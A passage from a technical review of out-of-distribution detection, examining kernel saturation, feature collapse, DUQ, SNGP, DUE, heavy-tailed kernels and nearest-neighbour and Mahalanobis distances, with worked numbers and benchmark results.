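The Gaussian kernel itself falls to 0.016 at 2.9σ. Beyond that distance, the approximate similarity of a pair is mostly noise and can even be negative. This distance is σ√(ln M) for M features, so adding features extends it very slowly. Reaching 4σ would take e¹⁶, or about 9 million features, and reaching 5σ would take about 72 billion.

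This noise worsens the effects of saturation but would do little harm on its own. An error of 0.016 is tolerable when familiar images have similarities of around 0.4 to one another, especially since PCA combines information from many training images. But when their true similarities are around 10⁻⁴⁰, the estimated similarities are almost entirely noise. The mapped vectors then point in practically random directions, and the directions that PCA keeps capture about the same share of every vector, whether or not the image is familiar.

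### An experiment that would separate the causes

Two extra tests of the plain Gaussian kernel would help separate the explanations. The first divides every feature vector by the average length of the training vectors and keeps γ fixed, which has the same effect as widening the bandwidth. Distances become small enough to keep kernel values from falling to near zero, but long vectors stay longer than short ones. The second test keeps the original bandwidth and computes the kernel exactly on a few thousand images, using the full reconstruction error.

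| Test | If saturation is the cause | If unequal lengths are the cause | If Fourier noise is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide all vectors by one average length | AUROC rises | AUROC stays low | AUROC rises |
| Compute the exact kernel at the original bandwidth | AUROC stays near 50% | AUROC stays low | AUROC rises |

The causes can combine, so a partial improvement is possible. Testing many bandwidths would show how much each cause contributes. As the bandwidth grows, the results should approach those of ordinary PCA, whose average AUROC was 57%. If no bandwidth did much better than that, unequal lengths would explain most of the improvement from normalisation. If some bandwidth came close to 87.5%, saturation would be the main cause.

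### The follow-up with a different approximation

The 2025 follow-up replaced random Fourier features with the Nyström method, which uses no random waves. This method describes all other images by their exact similarities to a set of landmarks, here 2,048 training images. The plain Gaussian kernel still failed, with an average AUROC of 35.44%, so Fourier noise can't be the whole explanation. Length normalisation raised the average AUROC to 91.02%, with an average FPR95 of 38.15%.

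An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tended to rank OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. Saturation could cause this too. If an image has no similarity to any landmark, its mapped features are all zero. If most training images also map to nearly zero, their average is nearly zero, so the image's reconstruction error is close to 0, which counts as a perfect match. The plain Laplacian kernel also had an AUROC below 50%, at 38.72%, while the polynomial kernel, which doesn't fall to 0 with distance, reached 64.65%.

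However, the plain Gaussian figures need checking. Their average FPR95 is 38.15%, so the detector rejected about 62% of OOD images while accepting 95% of familiar ones. That would imply an AUROC of at least 59%, unless many scores were tied. The average FPR95 is also identical to that of the normalised Gaussian kernel, although the results on the individual OOD sets differ. The paper doesn't explain either point. Many tied scores would be consistent with saturation, but the table could also contain a mistake.

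The follow-up gives better evidence about the normalised kernel. With randomly chosen landmarks, the Nyström version had an average AUROC of 87.17%, almost the same as the 87.53% with random Fourier features. The two approximations make different errors, so Fourier noise probably did little harm once the distances suited the bandwidth. Using the training images on which the network was least confident as landmarks raised the average to 91.02%, while using those on which it was most confident lowered it to 83.79%.

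Fang and colleagues conclude that length normalisation is indispensable and that the Gaussian kernel works best after it. Their tables support this for the settings they tried, but don't show that a plain Gaussian kernel with a well-chosen bandwidth would fail. The normalised kernel also needed tuning, because detection suffered when γ was too large or too small. The Nyström version was much more sensitive to γ than the Fourier version. Learning the kernel's parameters from the training labels improved detection in a further test.

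### Constant false alarms in OT-DETECT

A bandwidth that is too small can also make scores far too large. Das and Ganguly (2026) built *OT-DETECT*, a detector for attacks on industrial control systems, and tested it on a simulated four-tank water process. At each step, it compares the sensor readings with a prediction and records the difference, or residual. It stores 150 residuals from normal operation and 100 from attacks. Its score for a new residual is the logarithm of the ratio of two weighted kernel sums over the stored residuals, where the numerator's weights favour the attack residuals and the denominator's favour the normal ones. The detector keeps a running total of these scores, resets it to 0 whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h.

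Das and Ganguly tried three bandwidths and three thresholds on four types of attack. The table gives the false-alarm rate, the share of simulations in which the alarm went off before the attack began.

| Threshold h | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 6–13% | 0–1% |
| 50 | 87–99% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 60–87% | 0% | 0% |

They attribute the false alarms at σ = 0.1 to overfitting, and the 100% rates to a threshold that was too low. The formula suggests how the two are connected. If D₁ is the distance to the nearest normal residual and D₂ the distance to the nearest attack residual, the score with a small bandwidth is roughly

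(D₁² − D₂²) / 2σ²

Suppose a harmless residual lies 0.6 from the nearest normal example and 0.4 from the nearest attack example. Its score is about 0.4 with σ = 0.5 but 10 with σ = 0.1. The higher score is enough to set off the lowest alarm in a single step. With σ = 0.1, chance differences between individual stored examples can therefore outweigh the overall pattern.

The comparison exaggerates the effect because it uses the same thresholds for every bandwidth. By the rough formula, scores with σ = 0.1 are about 25 times as large as with σ = 0.5, so a threshold of 10 at σ = 0.5 corresponds to about 250 at σ = 0.1. Using normal data to set a separate threshold for each bandwidth would have removed many of the false alarms, but it would not have fixed a score that depends too heavily on a few stored examples.

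The widest bandwidth could also delay detection. For one type of attack and a threshold of 10, the average delay was 16 times as long with σ = 1 as with σ = 0.5. These results come from a simulated water process, and the detector had examples of attacks to learn from, so they illustrate the risk but don't show how common it is in detectors for AI systems.

### Checking held-out familiar inputs

An engineer can test for saturation of familiar inputs by measuring the share of held-out familiar inputs whose score sits at the floor. The floor is the value the detector gives when every similarity is 0, such as 0 for a kernel sum. The inputs must not be among the reference points, because each reference point has a similarity of 1 to itself. The engineer scores them as the deployed system would, including any rounding, and counts those at the floor or within the score's usual noise of it.

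Random Fourier features add noise that makes scores near zero hard to tell apart. The engineer can instead compute exact distances for a sample of familiar inputs and count those with no reference point within σ√(ln M), where M is the number of features. For 4,096 features, this distance is 2.9σ.

If the detector flags every input at the floor, its false-alarm rate is at least the share of familiar inputs that score there. That share has to stay below 5% for the usual threshold to work.

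A few hundred familiar inputs are enough for a first check. If none of 300 scores near zero, the true share that does is probably below 1%. The engineer should also check each class separately, because an overall share of 2% could mean that every input in 20 of 1,000 equally common classes scores near zero.

If the share is too high, the remedy depends on the method. For a largest similarity or a kernel sum, computing the score in the log domain removes the ties without changing the bandwidth. Gaussian processes, one-class support vector machines and kernel PCA combine similarities in ways that a final logarithm can't undo, so they need a wider bandwidth or rescaled features. After widening the bandwidth, the engineer should check that familiar scores still vary by more than the noise, because a bandwidth that is far too wide gives every input nearly the same score and still passes the floor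 test.

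## What if the network places unfamiliar inputs near the training data?

A kernel detector compares feature vectors, so it flags an unusual input only if the network gives that input unusual features. If the network gives it nearly the same features as a training example, their similarity is close to 1 and the detector accepts the input. Saturation doesn't cause this error, because the input is too close to the training example in feature space for the similarity to fall much. Taking logarithms or using more precise arithmetic doesn't help, because the network placed the two inputs close together before the detector computed their similarity.

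### Feature collapse in two dimensions

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the paper that introduced DUQ, named this problem feature collapse. In one of its examples, each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which both usually lie within a few units of 0. The correct label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so a network can classify well with x₁ as its only feature. The input (1, 1000) then has the same feature value as the familiar input (1, 0), so their similarity is exactly 1, although the inputs are 1,000 units apart.

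Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ represents. A doctor would want to know about the unusual value if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the network should ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. Training on the labels can't settle this, because it rewards only correct classification.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows this happening in a trained network. The two classes are round clusters of points in a plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An ordinary network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and one grid point that had been well away from both clusters ended up on top of a class. A network with the constraints described next kept that point apart from the class.

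### Training a network to preserve distance

Two properties prevent collapse. The features must change when the input changes (sensitivity), and a small change in the input must not cause a huge change in the features (smoothness). A network f with both properties is called bi-Lipschitz. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) gives the usual definition, with two positive constants c₁ and c₂ that hold for every pair of inputs:

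c₁‖x − r‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(r)‖ ≤ c₂‖x − r‖

With the lower bound, the Gaussian kernel's similarity must fall below a threshold τ once the input is more than (σ/c₁)√(2 ln(1/τ)) from the reference point. This distance grows as c₁ shrinks. If the network above had the features x₁ and 0.001x₂, then c₁ would be 0.001. With a bandwidth of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the bound would guarantee an alarm only for inputs more than 2,146 units away. The input (1, 1000) would still have a similarity of 0.61 to (1, 0).

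One way to get such bounds is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a learned change. Spectral normalisation estimates the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a chosen limit. According to *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025), if g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below 1, each block multiplies distances by something between 1 − α and 1 + α. These factors multiply across blocks, so the bounds for ten blocks with α = 0.5 are about 0.001 and 58, which allow severe distortion.

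In practice the guarantee often doesn't apply. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit to 3 because lower values hurt accuracy. A block with that limit can learn g(x) = −x, which cancels its input. They also found that batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step in such networks, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so they constrained it too.

The number of features is another obstacle. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the network reduces it to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this gives some different inputs the same features. At best, the network preserves distances only among the inputs it is likely to receive.

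Some experimental evidence supports spectral normalisation. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) measured how well networks preserve the ranking of distances between nearby inputs, as a correlation with a maximum of 1. Spectral normalisation raised this correlation for all eight methods tested, by 0.15 to 0.35. Weight decay, which also restrains a network's weights, changed it by only 0.01 on average, so restraining the weights in general doesn't explain the effect.

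The benefit for detection is less clear. When Kotelevskii and colleagues added spectral normalisation to networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs of NUQ and DDU rose by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points, but most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested DDU on brain signals and found no significant difference between constraining one layer and constraining all the convolutional layers.

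More drastic options guarantee that different inputs get different features. A reversible network does this, but DUQ's developers could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from one on larger problems. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* includes a version that appends the raw input to the features, so distances in the combined space can never be smaller than in the input space. For images, however, this brings back the pixel distances that detectors use features to avoid.

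### How DUQ works

DUQ trains the network and the kernel together. Each class c has a centre e_c, a list of n numbers, and a weight matrix W_c that converts the network's features into a vector of the same length. The similarity of an input to the class is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

The model predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its confidence. Dividing by n makes the bandwidth look smaller than it is. With n = 512 and σ = 0.1, the bandwidth in ordinary distance is 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3.

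For each training image, the loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. It adds −ln K_c for the correct class and −ln(1 − K_c) for each of the others. Minimising it pulls the image's features towards the centre of the correct class and pushes them away from the other centres.

DUQ uses a different rule for the centres, setting each one to a running average of the vectors W_c f(x) for its class. It updates this average after each batch of images, with 99% to 99.9% of the weight on earlier batches. These slow updates keep the centres steady while the network learns. The centres would still drift farther apart with every batch, so DUQ also penalises large network weights.

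None of this prevents collapse, because the loss is lowest when every image of a class lands exactly on its centre. DUQ therefore adds a gradient penalty:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how strongly the summed similarities respond to small changes in the input. The two-sided penalty grows when this response is too weak or too strong. On a two-dimensional test with two crescent-shaped classes, a one-sided penalty against strong responses left patches of high confidence outside the data, while the two-sided penalty produced high confidence only near the data.

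It is not clear why the penalty works as well as it does. It acts on only one direction of change at each training input, so a network could satisfy it and still be insensitive to changes in every other direction. The DUQ paper acknowledges this and calls its own explanation speculative.

The researchers tried values of σ up to 1 without the gradient penalty and chose σ = 0.1, which gave the highest validation accuracy. This method needs no OOD data, but accuracy is an indirect guide to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In the crescent test, changing σ did not affect accuracy, but the uncertainty looked right only when σ was small.

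For CIFAR-10, they chose the λ at which the network's confidence scores best separated its correct answers from its mistakes. They could not choose λ by accuracy, since a stronger penalty tends to reduce accuracy.

### Why training can stall

A small bandwidth can make a network like this hard to train at first. If the coordinates of W_c f(x) initially differ from those of the centre by about 1, and σ = 0.1, the features start 10 bandwidths from the centre. The similarity there is about 10⁻²², and its gradient seems too small to guide training, though whether training stalls depends on the loss.

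Let t be the distance to the correct centre in bandwidths, so K = exp(−t²/2). A squared-error loss, (1 − K)², has the slope

2t(1 − K)K

The slope of the kernel K = exp(−t²/2) is −tK, which goes to 0 far from the centre because K shrinks faster than t grows. DUQ's loss contains the term −ln K = t²/2. The logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves a slope of t, so the pull towards the centre gets stronger with distance.

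Software loses this advantage if it computes K first and adds a small constant ε before taking the logarithm. The slope then becomes tK/(K + ε), which also vanishes once K is much smaller than ε.

| Distance from the centre | Slope of (1 − K)² | Slope of −ln K | Slope of −ln(K + 10⁻¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| 3σ | 0.066 | 3 | 3 |
| 5σ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 5 |
| 10σ | 3.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 10 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

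The push from the wrong centres does fade with distance, but this is harmless because those centres are already far enough away.

The DUQ paper says that researchers abandoned an earlier generation of these networks partly because their gradients saturated, and that its loss solves the problem. The derivation supports the claim about the loss, as long as the code computes t²/2 directly.

### Results with DUQ

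The table gives the AUROC for two pairs of datasets. In the first, the familiar images show clothing (FashionMNIST) and the OOD images show handwritten digits (MNIST). In the second, the familiar images come from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images are photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

| Method | Clothing vs digits | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| DUQ without the gradient penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
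| One ordinary network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| Five ordinary networks combined | 86.1% | 93.3% |

On the clothing images, the kernel output alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, however, DUQ without the penalty was worse than an ordinary network. The researchers suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, which makes the network more likely to collapse them onto the centre. The penalty reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each round of training take almost four times as long.

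Most CIFAR-10 test images had a confidence close to 1, while the confidences of the house-number images were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Many of these OOD images were therefore outside the flat region near 0. For them, saturation was a smaller problem than features that lay too close to a centre.

DUQ was hard to scale up. Kotelevskii and colleagues tried to train it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet50, but it did not converge to a usable model. They blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. They still began by training only the DUQ output on top of a pretrained network, and training both together required careful tuning.

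The full version reached AUROCs of 88.7% to 91.1% on three OOD sets for CIFAR-100, though its scores varied widely between runs. On two OOD sets for ImageNet, it reached 73.3% and 71.4%. NUQ scored higher on all five sets.

They did not test the gradient penalty separately from their other changes, so its role is uncertain, but the formula suggests how it could cause trouble. The kernel is steepest one bandwidth from a centre, where its slope is about 6 when σ = 0.1. If changing the image by one unit changes DUQ's measured distance to the centre by one unit, the penalty at that point is about 640 with λ = 0.5, while the correct-class term of the loss is 0.5. Features moving towards their centre would have to pass through this region of high penalty.

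### SNGP and DUE

Two later methods replace DUQ's class centres with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance returns to its prior value when features are far from the training data. Both use spectral normalisation and residual connections to keep unfamiliar inputs far from that data in feature space.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the network's last layer with random Fourier features and trained weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that this layer returns a mean and a variance for each class score. By default, SNGP then shrinks the scores where the variance is high, which makes the class probabilities less confident.

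Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out a weakness of this approximation. A fixed number of random features makes the last layer a linear model with a fixed number of weights. With enough data, training determines all the weights precisely, and the variance falls everywhere, including in regions without data. In their one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between the data was very high with 1,000 training points, but with a million points it was as low in the gap as on the data.

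Their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), instead uses inducing points, a small number of artificial reference points that summarise the training data and whose positions the model learns. The kernel stays exact, so the variance still rises with distance from these points, however large the training set is. Ten points were enough for CIFAR-10. DUE starts with a bandwidth equal to the average distance between the features of random training examples, much like the median heuristic, and adjusts it during training.

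DUE builds on deep kernel learning, which trains a network and a Gaussian process together, and the paper's main finding is that this training actively encourages collapse. Its objective rewards a good fit to the labels and penalises complexity. Once the fit can't improve much further, the complexity penalty dominates. That penalty contains

ln |K + s²I|

where K is the matrix of similarities between training examples, s² is the noise variance and the bars denote the determinant. For two examples with similarity k, the determinant is (1 + s²)² − k². With s² = 0.01, the logarithm is 0.02 if the examples are far apart and −3.9 if they have identical features. The network can therefore lower the penalty by moving training examples together. When it does so by flattening whole directions of the input space, unfamiliar inputs get pulled in as well.

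Constraining the network greatly improved how well two deep kernel methods distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. SV-DKL's AUROC rose from 49.8%, no better than chance, to 95.9%, and GPDNN's rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. Classification accuracy was above 93% in every case, so it did not reveal the collapse. But the unconstrained versions also used an older type of network, VGG-19 instead of a Wide ResNet, so the constraint may explain only part of the improvement. An ordinary Wide ResNet with no Gaussian process already reached 93.2%, compared with 94.0% for both DUQ and SNGP, 95.8% for DUE and 96.7% for five networks combined.

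The 2026 *probly* benchmark is less favourable to these methods. The table gives its average AUROCs, but has no results for DUE, or for DUQ on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| DUQ | 85.7% | 90.2% | – | – |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
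| Ten networks combined | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

SNGP was worse than the ordinary network in all four columns. DUQ was worse on near-OOD images, but its gap on far-OOD images was within the variation between runs. The *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* review reports that SNGP matches an ensemble's OOD detection, but these results contradict that claim.

The benchmark may understate what SNGP can do. It mostly used settings from the original papers, and it set the limit for SNGP's spectral normalisation at 6, which is loose. The ImageNet networks also started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the constraint applied only during fine-tuning. Still, distance-preserving training doesn't reliably improve on an ordinary network.

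### A class hidden at zero

*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* instead builds several layers out of kernels. Each layer compares its input with learned centres and passes on a weighted sum of the similarities. The last layer gives each class a score between 0 and 1. As in DUQ, the loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so all the scores can be close to 0 at once, as they should be for an unfamiliar input.

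With ordinary training, the network placed centres near every class except one. Images of the remaining class had almost no similarity to any centre, so the early layers mapped them to the zero vector. A later layer placed a centre at zero and assigned inputs mapped there to the remaining class. This classifies the training data correctly, but the early layers also map inputs far from the training data to zero, so the network assigns them to that class with high confidence.

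Suppose class A lies near 0 and class B near 5, and the first layer has a single centre at 0 with a bandwidth of 1. Its output is 1 for an input at 0 and 0.000004 for an input at 5, so the second layer can recognise class B by how close the first layer's output is to 0. But the output also saturates near 0 for an input at 50, which therefore gets a class B score of 1, at least as high as that of any real member of the class, despite being far from both classes.

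The researchers call the remedy a depression mechanism. Each layer records the input's largest similarity to any of its centres, and the next layer multiplies its own similarities by that number. If an input is far from every centre in one layer, its scores in later layers stay near 0. In the example, the input at 50 now gets a class B score of 0. The input at 5 does too, so training must place a centre near class B. A recovery factor such as 1.05 keeps small reductions from building up across layers for familiar inputs.

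This did not work either, because the network learned to make one centre in each layer so wide that every input counted as close to it. The researchers responded by lowering a centre's maximum similarity as it widens.

Multiplying by numbers below 1 at every layer makes the training signal fade in deep networks, so the researchers used only four or five layers, usually on top of a large pretrained image model whose weights they left unchanged. A four-layer network trained directly on handwritten digits had an AUROC of 95% against both clothing and Japanese characters, and an FPR95 of 32% and 35% respectively.

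The next table shows AUROCs with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta. RMDS is a distance-based score computed from the same features.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer RBF network | 96.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 92.6% |
| Highest class probability | 86.7% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.6% | 96.1% | 77.5% | 94.7% |
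| RMDS | 98.3% | 99.2% | 83.8% | 96.3% |

Across four familiar datasets and two pretrained models, the RBF network beat the highest class probability in all 16 comparisons. RMDS, which doesn't require training any RBF layers, beat the RBF network in 14 of them.

The features mattered at least as much as the detector. With features from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the RBF network's near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 was 88.9% instead of 96.0%. The researchers suggest that general-purpose models are less prone to feature collapse because they learn from more data and aren't trained on class labels, but found no thorough study that tests this.

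## Do heavier-tailed kernels or plain distances work better?

RMDS is a plain distance with no kernel, and it beat the multi-layer RBF network in most comparisons on the same features. An engineer who can't retrain the network can also drop the kernel, or switch to one whose similarity falls more slowly with distance. The slower fall solves the numerical problem but causes a new one when the detector adds up similarities.

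### Four kernels compared

If t is the distance in bandwidths, the Gaussian kernel is exp(−t²/2) and the Laplacian is exp(−t). The other two kernels here fall like a power of distance instead of exponentially:

rational quadratic: 1 / (1 + t²/2)

inverse multiquadric: 1 / √(1 + t²)

Both have an adjustable exponent, and the exponents shown are common choices. The table's last two columns give distances, measured in bandwidths. One is the distance at which 1 − k rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The other is the distance within which 50,000 reference points together outweigh a single exact match.

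| Kernel | k at 2 | k at 10 | k at 100 | 1 − k becomes 1 | 50,000 points outweigh one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.14 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 3.4 × 10⁻²¹⁷² | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Laplacian | 0.14 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Rational quadratic | 0.33 | 0.020 | 0.00020 | 8,192 | 316 |
| Inverse multiquadric | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 34 million | 50,000 |

Far from the data, doubling the distance halves the value of the inverse multiquadric kernel and quarters that of the rational quadratic. Inputs 100 and 200 bandwidths away have inverse multiquadric similarities of 0.010 and 0.005, which are distinct even in 16-bit arithmetic.

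Heavier-tailed kernels also help with noise, while taking the logarithm of Gaussian similarities doesn't. With 4,096 random Fourier features, the approximation error hides Gaussian similarities beyond 2.9 bandwidths, but it hides inverse multiquadric similarities only beyond 64 bandwidths.

If a detector keeps only the largest similarity, it ranks inputs by nearest-neighbour distance however heavy the kernel's tail is, apart from rounding effects. The tail otherwise affects the ranking only when the detector combines several similarities.

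### When distant reference points outweigh a close one

Suppose 49,999 of 50,000 training examples form one tight cluster, and the last is an example of a rare type, 100 bandwidths away. A new input of the rare type, which should count as familiar, lies half a bandwidth from that example. An out-of-distribution input lies halfway between the rare example and the cluster, 50 bandwidths from each.

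| Kernel | Sum for the familiar input | Sum for the OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.88 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵³⁹ |
| Laplacian | 0.61 | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Rational quadratic | 10.9 | 40.0 |
| Inverse multiquadric | 500.9 | 999.8 |

The two kernels with exponential tails rank these inputs correctly, even though the OOD input's Gaussian sum underflows to 0. The other two rank the OOD input as more familiar. In the familiar input's inverse multiquadric sum, the close match contributes less than 0.2%, and the many distant points contribute the rest.

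More features make this worse. A kernel sum can estimate density only if the kernel has a finite integral over the whole space, which in d dimensions requires a tail that falls faster than t⁻ᵈ. In a feature space with 2,048 dimensions, the tails of these two kernels fall far too slowly. Their sums mostly measure how far an input is from the bulk of the data, so they penalise small classes that lie away from it.

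Summing over only the nearest few reference points avoids the problem, but a detector that does this could just as well use the distances themselves.

### A theorem in favour of heavy tails

The best theoretical case for heavy tails comes from statistics. A kernel Stein discrepancy measures how well a set of points represents a target distribution with density p. Statisticians use it to check algorithms that are supposed to draw samples from p. With b(x) as the gradient of ln p(x), it assigns each pair of points the value

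k₀(x, y) = b(x)·b(y) k(x, y) + b(x)·∇_y k(x, y) + b(y)·∇_x k(x, y) + ∇_x·∇_y k(x, y)

The discrepancy is the square root of the average of k₀ over all pairs, including each point paired with itself. If the sample comes from p, the discrepancy approaches 0 as the sample grows, so a value near 0 should indicate a good sample.

Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, proved that it may not. Take a standard normal target in d dimensions, with d at least 3, and a kernel that falls, along with its derivatives, faster than r^(−α), where r is distance and

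α = 1 / (1/2 − 1/d)

If a kernel decays faster than distance to the power −α, the discrepancy can go to 0 for a sequence of samples that never approaches the target. The exponent α is 6 in three dimensions and falls towards 2 as dimensions are added. All kernels with exponential tails, including the Gaussian, decay fast enough to have this problem.

Their counterexample scatters n points at least 2 ln n apart, inside a ball of radius 2n^(1/d) ln n. The similarities between different points soon become negligible, so only the n pairs of a point with itself matter. For a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1, each of these contributes ‖x‖² + d. Dividing their sum by the n² pairs gives

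discrepancy² ≈ (1/n²) Σ (‖xᵢ‖² + d) ≤ 4(ln n)² · n^(2/d − 1) + d/n

In three or more dimensions the exponent 2/d − 1 is negative, so the bound goes to 0 even though the points keep spreading out. In two dimensions the exponent is 0 and this argument fails. In one dimension, Gorham and Mackey proved that the common kernels work.

The inverse multiquadric, (c² + r²)^β, avoids the failure for a broad class of targets when β is between −1 and 0. The discrepancy then goes to 0 only if the sample converges to the target. The version in the tables has β = −1/2. A power-law tail alone isn't enough, because β = −2 fails in more than four dimensions. The rational quadratic above has β = −1, the borderline case that neither theorem covers. If b(x) stays bounded, as it does for many heavy-tailed targets, every kernel that vanishes at infinity can fail, including the inverse multiquadric with β between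 −1 and 0.

In one experiment, Gorham and Mackey drew 500 points from a normal distribution, added a random amount between 0 and 1 to one coordinate of each, and tested whether the discrepancy revealed the change. With the Gaussian kernel, the test detected the change every time in five dimensions, 29% of the time in 15, and 2% in 25. With the inverse multiquadric kernel, it detected the change every time in all three cases.

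Bandwidth may explain part of that gap. Typical points in 25 dimensions are about 7 apart, so a Gaussian with a bandwidth of 1 gives them a similarity of about 10⁻¹¹. A wider Gaussian might have done better. A different experiment set both kernels' bandwidths by the median heuristic and used the discrepancy to reweight a sample. The inverse multiquadric still gave more accurate estimates of the target's mean, which is better evidence that the tail itself matters. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) cautions that even with the inverse multiquadric, a small discrepancy may guarantee little in unfavourable cases.

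The theorem applies only partly to OOD detection. It concerns a whole set of points and a known density, while a detector usually scores one input against stored examples. Vanishing similarities also make a bad sample look good in a Stein discrepancy, whereas in a kernel sum they make an input look unfamiliar, which is usually correct. The closest parallel is a detector that rates an input as more familiar when similarities vanish, such as the kernel-matrix formula of Fang and colleagues. The theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary Gaussian detector misses far inputs.

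### Nearest-neighbour distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scored each input by its distance to its k-th nearest training example. They first divided every feature vector by its length, and used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

Length normalisation was essential, lowering the FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, so without normalisation two familiar images could be farther apart than a familiar image and an OOD one.

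Unlike the raw distance, which grows without limit, the version that works cannot exceed 2. Its score still changes steadily with the angle between feature vectors, so it doesn't saturate the way a Gaussian kernel does.

Sun and colleagues also proved that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses a nearest-neighbour estimate of the density. The proof relies on the unrealistic assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly outside the dense regions of the training data.

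### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector compares an input with class centres instead of individual examples. For feature vector x and class centre μ_c, the squared distance is

(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

where Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class centres, shared by all classes. The detector uses the smallest value over all classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Apart from a constant factor, this is the exponent of a Gaussian kernel with a separate bandwidth for each direction. The detector never takes the exponential, so the score doesn't saturate.

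In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance did worse than nearest neighbours. With ordinary training, its average FPR95 was 37.9% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on ImageNet, compared with 30.8% and 54.0% for nearest neighbours.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of the weakness to the length of feature vectors. The Mahalanobis method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, but in many networks feature lengths vary far more than this allows, both within and between classes. The variation inflates the shared covariance Σ, which shrinks the distances. An input whose features are all near 0 has a squared distance of about μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c from the mean μ_c of class c, which may be lower than that of many familiar inputs. Images of a single colour cause little activity in a network, so they often have short feature vectors and pass as familiar.

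To fix this, they again divided each feature vector by its length, before estimating the centres and Σ. They tested it on 44 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets.

| Detector | Average FPR95 over 44 networks |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, normalised lengths | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised lengths | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions already had feature lengths that fitted the Gaussian assumption. The ranking of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours in the table is also the reverse of the earlier one, so results from one or two networks don't reliably show which distance is better.

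Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. Across three networks, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests, and the normalised version failed none. The ordinary distance can't saturate, but it missed images that look nothing like photographs because the network gave them ordinary-looking features. Distances depend on the feature space as much as kernels do, so feature collapse makes both fail.

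### Extreme training examples

Stored examples can also distort the distances. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that some training features lie far from the rest and that these were, on average, closer to near-OOD images than to familiar ones.

Suppose nearly all the training examples have a feature value between −2 and 2, but one has a value of 8. An OOD input at 7 is only 1 away from that example, so it looks familiar. Feature Bank Enhancement limits each stored feature to a range around its average, set by a chosen percentile of the training deviations. It leaves the new input's features unchanged. If the limit here is 2, the stored 8 becomes 2, and the OOD input is now 5 away from it.

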